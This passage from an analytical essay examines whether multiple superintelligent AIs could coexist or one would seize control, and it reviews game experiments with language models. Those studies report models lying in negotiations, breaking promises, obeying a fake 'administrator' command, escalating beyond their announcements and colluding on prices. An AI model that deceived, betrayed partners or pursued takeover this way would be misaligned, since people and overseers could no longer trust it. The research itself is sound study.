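Millidge compares the contest between AIs to empire-building video games, in which a bigger empire has more cities, science and soldiers, and so wins more land. Against the computer, one player usually keeps growing until they win. When several people play, the others normally combine against the leader, much as the weaker AIs did in the earlier examples.

Compounding growth widens one AI's relative lead over another only if the leader keeps growing faster, but over very long periods even a tiny difference in growth rates can produce a large lead. If two AIs start out equal and one grows by 2.1 per cent a year while the other grows by 2 per cent, the faster one is three times as strong after about 1,100 years.

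But growth at a constant percentage can't continue for that long in space. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume within an AI's reach grows at most with the cube of time. At a steady speed of expansion, doubling the volume takes another 260 years after the first 1,000 years, and another 260,000 years after the first million. If one AI expands at 99 per cent of the speed of light and another expands in a different direction at 98 per cent, the faster one ends up with only about 3 per cent more space, however long they continue. Compounding growth is a greater threat to coexistence early on, while the AIs are still filling the solar system.

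Economies of scale could also concentrate power. A large company can spread the cost of an improvement over more sales. A change that saves half a cent per transaction may be worth little to one restaurant but a lot to a chain with thousands of branches. Merging a monopoly with its monopoly supplier can also lower prices and raise their combined profit. Suppose a chip maker spends $2 on each chip and sells to a single computer maker, which has no other costs and can sell 10 − P computers at a price of $P. If each company sets its own price, the chip maker charges $6, the computer maker sells two computers at $8, and together they earn $12. If they merged, they would sell four computers at $6 and earn $16.

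Human companies stop growing at some point because the difficulty of coordinating people rises faster than their number. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that AI would remove this limit. If all the workers were AIs with the chief executive's goals, none would hide information for its own benefit, and the company would no longer have to monitor them. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AI shouldn't run everything. A country that put its whole economy under one AI might then out-compete those that didn't.

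Separate AIs could get many of the same gains by contract. The chip maker could charge $2 per chip plus a fixed fee, and the two companies would earn $16 between them without merging. Economies of scale also lead to a single owner only if they continue up to the size of the whole economy. If they stop at a tenth of that size, ten AIs can be as efficient as one.

### Selection for expansion

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition among AIs would work like natural selection and favour those that are best at spreading. Suppose two AIs start at the same size. One puts all its income into growth and expands by 2 per cent a year, while the other spends a tenth of its income on its present wants and expands by 1.8 per cent. After 1,000 years the first is about seven times as large as the second, and after 5,000 years it is about 18,000 times as large.

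This kind of selection favours a type of AI rather than a single AI, so several equally expansionist AIs could remain. But peace among them might be harder to keep if the AIs content with a fixed share had all fallen behind.

A patient AI could escape the selection pressure toward growth by postponing its other goals. If it cares about the distant future as much as the present, it will put everything into growth at first and later use the resources it gains for its ultimate goals, whatever they are. Selection also requires differences that AIs pass on to their successors, and AIs that copied themselves exactly and checked the copies for errors would have few such differences.

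Selection would not necessarily favour the AI with the most copies. Levine and Modica (2013) argue in *Anti-Malthus* that when societies expand through conflict, the long run favours institutions that produce a lot of free resources and direct them towards state power, rather than institutions that make people best off or a large population living at subsistence. An AI that copied itself until it needed all its energy to run the copies would similarly have no energy left for defence.

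### Specialisation, diminishing returns and distance

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of a book on cooperation between humans and AIs, presents specialisation as the main reason to hope that many AIs could coexist. Even an AI that is better than its neighbours at everything can gain by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest. If an economy of specialists solves problems better than one universal AI could, no specialist gains by replacing the others.

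The weakness of this argument is that one owner can run many specialists. A conqueror might seize its rivals' hardware, copy their skills, and then have the same division of labour without trading for it. *Paths to singleton* points out that potential victims could prevent this by modifying themselves so that their algorithms or hardware become useless if seized. Specialisation would then protect them, because conquest would destroy most of their value to the conqueror.

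Diminishing returns could make it unprofitable, as well as slow, for a leader to pull further ahead. For an economy of any size, research beyond some level of intelligence costs more than it earns. AIs below that level gain by catching up, while those above it have no commercial reason to go further until the economy grows. This limit fails if an AI invests for military reasons, or if research stays more profitable than everything else.

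A temporary lead may also be hard to use. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) notes that nearly seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first atomic bomb test. Wu argues that rivals can usually build enough to resist a breakthrough before its discoverer can use it to dominate them. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, this amounts to assuming that defence is quick and the lag is short, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt. Wu claims only that several AIs could coexist for a significant time, not forever.

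Distance is a more durable obstacle to central control. A message to the nearest star and back takes more than eight years. For a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human, that would be like waiting more than 8,000 years for an answer. Copies of one AI around different stars would have to make nearly all their decisions alone. They could still act as a singleton if their goals stayed identical, but every redesign could make those goals diverge.

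### Whether space favours the defender

Millidge thinks that war over long distances in space mostly favours a defender that has had enough time to prepare. An AI established around another star can use all the energy and materials there, while an attacker has only what it can send. The attacker also relies on old information. If the target is ten light years away, the attacker sees it as it was ten years ago. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light then takes 20 years to arrive, so it meets defences 30 years newer than those the attacker saw at launch.

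Destroying things may be easier than capturing them. A fleet has to slow down to capture anything, but a projectile can strike at full speed, and each kilogram moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about 3 million tonnes of TNT. If a projectile were launched at that speed from ten light years away, the defender would see the launch ten years before impact, but at 99 per cent of the speed of light it would have only 37 days' warning. Because the attacker has to aim years in advance, the defender could still protect itself by spreading out over many small objects and changing their orbits unpredictably. Distance therefore seems likely to protect an AI well against conquest or complete elimination, but less well against serious damage.

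AIs also become harder to eliminate as they settle more places. If a conqueror had an independent 90 per cent chance of taking each of its rivals' 100 star systems, its chance of taking them all would be about 1 in 38,000. If the rivals settled one more system every year, that chance would shrink by a tenth each year, easily fast enough for the yearly risks to add up to a finite total. But if all the rivals' systems shared a flaw, the chances would be far from independent, and one attack might work everywhere.

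If settled regions are so hard to take, control over the first wave of settlement is extremely valuable. Millidge points out that one AI might win most of the reachable universe without destroying its rivals on Earth if it stopped them from launching self-replicating probes. It could perhaps do this by taking most of the sun's energy. The rivals might keep enough power to survive, so the solar system would still be multipolar, but their share of all resources would shrink towards zero.

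Millidge estimates that such a ban might have to last for thousands or even millions of years, until the leader's colonies in distant galaxies were too strong to displace. Suppose one AI launches probes at 50 per cent of the speed of light, and ten years later a rival launches probes at 51 per cent. The rival's probes take the lead 510 years after the first launch, at a distance of 255 light years. Our galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so the later probes would reach nearly all of it first.

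An AI that saw a rival preparing such a ban would have a strong reason to attack while it still could. A defensive advantage in space could therefore make the first few decades more dangerous, even as it made the distant future safer. The AIs could avoid this early danger by dividing space between them and launching together. Once each had settled its own part, the difficulty of attack would help enforce the border, so neither would need to trust the other.

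### Conflict between societies in the long run

*Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica, 2022) models how two societies can alternate over history between a balance of power, in which each holds one of two pieces of land, and a hegemony, in which one occupies both. In each period, a group in one society gets a chance to attack its neighbour or, if it lives under occupation, to revolt. The group usually does nothing because of the losses conflict would bring, but occasionally conditions make conflict attractive. Both sides then choose how much effort to make, which affects their odds of winning but never guarantees victory.

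The result depends heavily on outsiders who can interfere with the two societies but can't easily be attacked by either. England played this role in the long conflict between France and its neighbours to the east. Outsiders help rebels against a hegemony and hinder an aggressor in a balance of power. For instance, 8,000 French soldiers and a French fleet fought alongside 11,000 Americans in the last decisive battle of the American War of Independence.

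Societies also differ in how much their military elites take from their commercial elites. Levine and Modica call a society "extractive" if the military takes a lot and "inclusive" if it takes much less. When conflict is rare, the model is nearly always in one of three arrangements.

| Outsiders | Fortifications | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| weak | effective or not | one extractive society rules both lands |
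| strong | effective | balance between two extractive societies |
| strong | ineffective | balance between two inclusive societies |

The last row applies only if the inclusive societies are inclusive enough. They do better without good fortifications, even though an extractive society has the advantage in a direct contest with an inclusive one. The commercial elites who run an inclusive society gain nothing from ruling a second country, so they have no reason to conquer their neighbour and make little effort to hold it if they do. Good fortifications let them keep it anyway, but without fortifications the occupied society soon frees itself and the balance returns.

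Levine and Modica use this to explain why Europe had competing, fairly inclusive states after cannon made old walls obsolete, while China had extractive hegemonies after the Mongol conquests weakened its outsiders. Two variables can't explain that much history on their own. Their data are more useful for rejecting the common assumption that military competition normally produces a balance of power.

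When conflict is rarer, the arrangement that is more resistant to change dominates even more. In the model, the expected time before an arrangement changes is roughly e^(σr), where r measures its resistance to change and σ is larger when conflict is rarer. If two arrangements differ in r by 0.2, one lasts about 55 times as long as the other at σ = 20 and about 22,000 times as long at σ = 50. Superintelligences that almost never fought might therefore spend nearly all of history in whichever arrangement was slightly harder to overturn.

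Whether a balance of power lasts also depends on which side starts conflicts. Levine and Modica compare their results with two related models. In Dziubiński and colleagues' model, a technology of war that favours the richer side leads to constant fighting and then hegemony. In Bilancini and colleagues' model, a balance can last only if the weaker groups are the ones likely to start a conflict.

Outsiders have to be strong to keep rival powers coexisting peacefully. Levine and Modica's *Intervention and Peace* (2017) documents that outside intervention is an important source of prolonged conflict. In an earlier draft (2016), they found that without intervention, peace generally comes after the weaker side is defeated. Strong enough intervention can keep both sides alive in what they call a "hot peace", but a weaker outsider may only prevent either side from winning.

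It is unclear what could act as an outsider among superintelligences. An AI around another star would be hard to attack, but the distance would also make it hard for that AI to interfere. It would lack England's advantage of being able to reach the continent more easily than continental powers could reach England. A hidden group of AIs near the others might come closer to having that advantage, as long as it could strike without revealing its location.

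The larger difference is that a destroyed AI cannot revolt as an occupied society can. Without revolts, a hegemony in the model would be permanent, and every balance of power would eventually end because each attack has some chance of success. Strong outsiders could only delay that end. Levine and Modica also assume that each group considers only the current period, so the model leaves out the patience and foresight of superintelligences. It therefore supports lasting plurality only if defeated AIs can still recover, or if the AIs find a way to stop attacking one another altogether.

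### Law among unlike minds

Human societies use law to limit attacks among their members. In *Prefer Law To Values* (Hanson, 2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares deciding what robots to build with choosing a country to move to. A migrant mostly wants neighbours who keep the peace and are good to trade with, and has little reason to check their answers to surveys about values. Hanson concludes that a law everyone can accept matters most in the long run.

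*Seek Peace, Not Values*, also by Hanson, adds that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to live in peace with strangers. The parties need languages they can translate and shared expectations of how others will behave, but they don't need to want the same things. Wanting the same things can even cause conflict. Someone who likes sea views doesn't have to compete for them with rich neighbours who prefer mountains. Two AIs that need different materials would have less to fight over than two copies of the same design that each want everything for themselves.

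Hanson recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include both. The same advice could help AIs from different developers. If an AI trades with members of every group, a war between groups would harm its interests whichever side it took.

But somebody has to enforce the law. If one enforcer can overpower everyone else, the world is already a singleton. If the AIs enforce it together, they have to stop an aggressor before its conquests make it too strong. Suppose there are ten equally powerful AIs, and one of them can double its power with each round of conquest. It holds more than half of all power after three rounds. With 100 AIs it needs six rounds, so having ten times as many members only doubles the time available for a response.

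The Foresight Institute models an order of many coexisting superintelligences on the United States Constitution, which divides power among institutions that check one another. The Constitution's designers accepted a slower government in return for a lower risk of tyranny. A small member of a large system gains by upholding the rules, because they let it benefit from everyone else's work. The Foresight Institute warns that a member can lose this reason to uphold the rules if it grows so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger.

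*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, by the institute's Allison Duettmann, lists the dangers of a world with many AIs, including constant takeover attempts and agreements that fail because everyone has a private reason to break them. Duettmann suggests that AI can help with these problems. AIs acting for different parties could find deals, negotiate them and check in advance that everyone would comply. Computer systems could give each component only the access it needs, so an attacker who broke into one part would not control the whole.

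These tools can both help and undermine checks and balances, which work partly because officials find it hard to conspire. As in the alliance of three, AIs that can make binding commitments to one another endanger any that are left out. A constitution for AIs would have to make forming such a conspiracy harder than joining an effort to stop one.

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies to Hanson that AIs able to merge their goals would have no reason to use law among themselves. Whether that is true depends on whether merging or law improves faster. In the earlier example, where each AI spent 2.5 per cent of its income on arms, merging was the better choice only if the successor had less than a 2.5 per cent chance of failing completely. If good law reduced the cost of keeping the peace to 0.5 per cent of income, that chance would have to be below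 0.5 per cent. Cheap and reliable law therefore gives AIs a reason not to merge, and Dai's argument is strongest if building a trustworthy successor turns out to be easier than policing a rival.

Even if the AIs never fight, the possibility of voluntary merger adds to the yearly risk that plurality will end. A law could forbid mergers above a certain size, as competition law sometimes does for companies, but the AIs could repeal it if they all wanted to merge. Many superintelligences can coexist forever only if at least two of them have a lasting reason to refuse to merge, such as goals that only they themselves can carry out, or are too far apart to merge.

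## How present AI agents behave in games of alliance and betrayal

Nobody can test these arguments on superintelligences, but researchers have put current AI agents into small versions of the same situations. The agents are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each receives a written description of a game and replies with a move, often with its reasons. The results show how well current AIs follow the logic of threats, promises and shifting power, but they are much weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

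### When the game is likely to end soon

In theory, cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma collapses when the players expect few enough further rounds. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested this in a series of tournaments. In most of them, 24 players met in pairs: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic programs such as tit for tat, which copies its opponent's last move. The points were the same as in the earlier examples. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models knew that chance. Each tournament had five phases, and players that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next.

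| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Under this scoring, theory says players should defect when the chance of another round is below one half, and Gemini followed the theory closely. In the tournament with the shortest matches, it defected almost every time and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had been eliminated by the third phase.

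Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini as even more cooperative when matches were very short, but the rise in its cooperation rate to 96 per cent may mean little. Those matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves were opening moves, and this model nearly always opened by cooperating. The few times an opponent exploited it and the match continued, it usually retaliated. Each tournament also ran only once.

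*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 and found little difference in how much models cooperated with a regular partner. This also fits the theory, because the threshold for cooperation under its point values is again one half, and it tested only chances above that.

Neither experiment tests whether cooperation breaks down when the players know which round is last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could message each other cooperated between 89 and 95 per cent of the time through round 15, the latest point at which the game could end. This looked like such a test until a corrected version of the paper explained that nobody had told the models about the limit, so they had no last round to reason back from.

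A high chance of meeting again does not guarantee cooperation either. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), two or three copies of the same model played together with a 99 per cent chance of another round. In experiments with seven models and four games, letting models recall more of the past made them less willing to cooperate. In theory a longer memory should help, since an agent cannot punish a betrayal it has forgotten. Tewolde and colleagues saw something similar when models judged partners by reputation, and suggest that models may handle long histories badly, a problem a superintelligence presumably would not have.

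### Contracts, mediators and selection

In their main experiment, Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of making it in a player's own interest to cooperate. They told six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to maximise their own points in four games. When the models played a game only once, the newer ones nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

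The models then played under four arrangements. Under repetition, they kept the same partner. Under reputation, they met a new partner each round and saw its record. Under mediation, they could hand their move to a mediator, a published set of rules that chose moves according to who else had delegated. A mediator works much like the readable programs described earlier. Under contracts, they could agree to payments between them that depended on what each did. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

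The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column gives the result after simulated selection, in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| single game, no help | 7% | 2% |
| reputation | 23–32% | not calculated |
| repetition | 59% | 99% |
| mediator | 70% | 100% |
| contracts | 80% | 100% |

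Competition therefore spread whatever behaviour the rules rewarded. It removed the more cooperative models when the game had no repetition, mediators or contracts. When the game had one of these, it instead removed models that wasted chances to cooperate. This matches the earlier example in which cooperators outgrew defectors only if they could recognise each other.

The experimenters' software carried out every contract payment, so no model had to rely on its partner to pay. Equal superintelligences would first have to find their own way to enforce contracts, which makes the advantage of contracts in these experiments less encouraging for them. The poor result for reputation may matter less, because two or three superintelligences would deal with the same partners repeatedly.

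Models from different developers also respond very differently to the same incentives. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical models decided how much to contribute to a common pool. Claude cooperated 100 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 99.7 per cent, Gemini 96 per cent, DeepSeek 64 per cent, Grok 16 per cent and Qwen never. Grok was honest about rarely cooperating, but Qwen broke 13 per cent of its 143 explicit promises, roughly ten times the rate of any other model. With differences this large, a test of one model is weak evidence of how AIs in general would behave.

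### Alliances when only one player can win

Alliances need at least three players. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a simplified four-player version of the board game Risk. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two regions of the map, and the first to reach its goal wins. Players can negotiate in private and send each other troops, but their promises aren't binding. The researchers ran more than 1,100 games with six models, and 40 people also played against the models.

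The models reached a deal in 94 per cent of their negotiations and kept about 70 per cent of what they had agreed. People kept 65 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. In a fifth of negotiations, a model's private reasoning showed that it had sent a deceptive message. A model can evidently be a fairly reliable partner and still lie when lying is useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best player among the models, sent deceptive messages in 31 per cent of its negotiations but kept 78 per cent of its agreements, more than people did.

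In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted, and allied with both Blue and Green. On turn 6, Yellow persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow, but Yellow pretended to forgive Blue and kept using its support. On turn 17, Yellow attacked Blue and won.

O'Neill and colleagues then changed what one player could do, or how they instructed it.

| Change to one player | Games it won | Agreements it kept |
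|---|---|---|
| none | 22% | 71% |
| no negotiation | 12% | – |
| deal with one partner only | 17% | 77% |
| deceive when useful | 33% | 62% |

A player without allies did badly, and a treacherous player did best. Sticking to one partner made a model more loyal. The model also won less often, though that could be due to chance. Deceit helped against opponents that accepted most offers without a counter-offer, so it might help less if everyone learned to expect it.

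Results are similar in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for Europe. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. The models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises overall, but the rate depended heavily on what they had promised.

| Promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
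| to stay neutral | 10–30% |
| to respect a defensive pact | 19–49% |
| to join an attack | 60–78% |
| to support another player's units | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep the promises that require them to give up little and break those that would limit their freedom most. Lack of skill probably explains part of this pattern. Staying neutral requires no skill, but the models often made mistakes when writing orders to support another unit, and the method counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

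Betrayal was more common between neighbours, which are natural allies early in the game and rivals later. For every model except Claude Opus 4, relations with the other players worsened steeply as the model gained territory. Weaker AIs would need to respond to a leader's growth in something like this way in order to combine against it.

OpenAI's o3 grew large while staying on good terms with the other players. Duffy and colleagues suspect that its friendships also held it back by making it less likely to take territory from its allies. On average, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when players could not send messages, but by only 0.65 points when they could, a lead too small to distinguish from chance.

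In a separate test, all six other powers treated Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of messages to win them over. Lies worked in 11 per cent of attempts, and a fake command from an "administrator" worked in 31 per cent. All six ran on the same small model, so one trick could work on every member of the alliance. A coalition of similar superintelligences might also share a weakness that its enemy could exploit.

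These games provide almost no evidence about whether allies would stay together after a victory, because their rules lead players towards a single winner. *Cooperate to Compete* told the models that only one player could win, so every alliance was temporary from the start. The experiments on human allies, who could share the prize, are better evidence on this question.

### Reading each other's programs

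A program equilibrium works only if each agent can understand the other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) begins by testing whether language models can understand such code. The researchers showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models had more trouble predicting programs that made random choices.

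An error rate of 12 per cent would do little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but it could be too high for an AI deciding whether to disarm. The earlier limit for that decision was 8 per cent. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes on the same test. But the programs were short scripts, and a large neural network is far harder to predict.

In a second experiment, agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent revised its program after seeing the opponent's previous version. Some agents had instructions only to score points, others to score points without deceiving anyone, and a third group to deceive where that would help. Only the third group regularly wrote code designed to mislead, but its agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs read the opponent's code most in the first round. Later, the agents relied more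 on what they had learned between rounds.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated selection among the three types. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid collecting coins and can hurt a rival by taking coins of its colour, the agents that pursued only points took over the population. Both results are consistent with Tennenholtz's theorem.

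*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently presents the same basic idea, that language models can interpret one another's programs well enough to make this kind of game practical. But the main obstacle for superintelligences is that they could show one program and secretly run another, which was impossible in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment.

### Simulated nuclear crises

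In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action, then chose their actual one without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because its opponents exploited its restraint, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign when its opponent had just predicted a purely conventional attack. A random accident built into the simulation turned the campaign into all-out war.

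This looks like the reasoning of a player who knows which round is the last, when a reputation for restraint is useful only for making the final attack a surprise. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without, such as a regime fighting for survival. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

Claude's promises also became less reliable as the stakes rose. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see its record but failed to adjust. A long history of honesty when the stakes are low may therefore be poor evidence of how an AI will act when they are high.

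In every crisis game between a rising power and a declining one, Payne found models reasoning that they should act before the balance shifted, which resembles the motive for preventive war. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that warning as a reason to attack. Also, in Powell's theory the declining side has reason to hurry, not the rising one.

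In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most peaceful action any of them took was returning to the starting position, which made up 7 per cent of choices. Nuclear threats usually failed, with opponents backing down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. If superintelligences behaved like this, even a wide range of deals that both sides preferred to fighting would not keep the peace, because the weaker side would never offer the necessary concession. But the simulation always declared a winner, so the models may have had little reason to settle for less than a win.

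Payne also suggests that credible threats can speed up a war, citing a game in which two copies of Claude treated each other's signals as credible, reached nuclear use by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 were about as credible to each other, and their game lasted the full 40 turns. Each pairing played only one game, so the difference could easily come from the models' general tendencies rather than the credibility of their threats.

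### Training in a world that does not respond

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of building AI does not teach it to cooperate. Developers train models on a fixed body of text, adjust them with a fixed reward system, and measure them on fixed tests. Nothing in this process has its own goals or changes its behaviour in response to the model, unlike the people, institutions and other AIs that the model meets after release.

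The paper illustrates the problem with competing AI systems that book restaurant tables. Each learns to make fake bookings to guarantee its own users a table. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, since the more an AI exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason they have to change it. The false demand also raises prices. Hundreds of people cannot eat while tables stand empty, even though every system has done its job well.

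Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a group settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. This makes their argument relevant to two AIs that might commit to incompatible demands. Each could be very good at finding its best reply to a fixed opponent, yet they could still end up fighting because neither had learned to settle on a division with an opponent that was also adapting.

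One objection is that a superintelligence could predict how others would adapt. Trivedi and colleagues reply that a powerful new AI creates situations for which no past data exist, that others will react to being predicted, and that their reactions could combine in too many ways to model. This reply is convincing for a system that only extrapolates from old data, but less convincing for one that can work out a new game from its rules, as the models in *CoopEval* partly did. Their most common reasons for cooperating were self-interest and strategic equilibrium, and the researchers had not specially trained them to cooperate.

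Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition will weed out AIs that cannot cooperate only when partners meet repeatedly, can identify each other and can punish betrayal, and when selection works before too much damage is done. They also point to language models that set prices for competing sellers and learned to keep prices high without being told to collude. This is successful cooperation for the sellers, but it harms everyone else. Cooperation between superintelligences could harm people in the same way.

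Two equal superintelligences would easily meet the first two conditions but would struggle to meet the others. A destroyed victim cannot punish its attacker, and the winner has no rivals left from which to learn better behaviour. Superintelligences would therefore have to know how to cooperate before their first dangerous encounter, either from training with other adaptive agents or by reasoning it out.

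### What present experiments leave out

No agent in these experiments could permanently take a rival's hardware or stop it from pursuing its goals, although players could knock each other out of a board game and selection could remove a type of model from a tournament. A model that lost a simulated nuclear war started the next game unchanged. The results are therefore most relevant to repeated dealings between AIs that can survive a betrayal.

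Language models have also been trained on a great deal of human writing about strategy, including the prisoner's dilemma and the Cold War. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers less useful. But a model could still have learned from a textbook the general rule that cooperation makes sense when many rounds are likely to remain. The models also do not simply copy people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that groups of models can resemble human groups in a networked prisoner's dilemma even though the agents do not behave like people individually.

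Small changes in wording may also affect the results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) urges researchers to check whether their findings survive such changes. Its test keeps the points in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and varies only how the prompt presents the game, the player's persona and the record of past moves. Direct instructions can have a large effect. When O'Neill and colleagues encouraged models to deceive, the share of negotiations with a deceptive message rose from 21 to 83 per cent. Much of the behaviour in these games may therefore be obedience to a prompt, whereas a superintelligence might have lasting goals of its own.

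A closer test would repeat McBride and Skaperdas's experiment on armed peace with AI agents in place of students. If the agents fought more often when they expected the game to last longer, they would at least be responding to the danger that ordinary prisoner's dilemmas leave out. Researchers could then lower the cost of arms, or let the agents agree to disarm and inspect each other, and see whether peace lasted.
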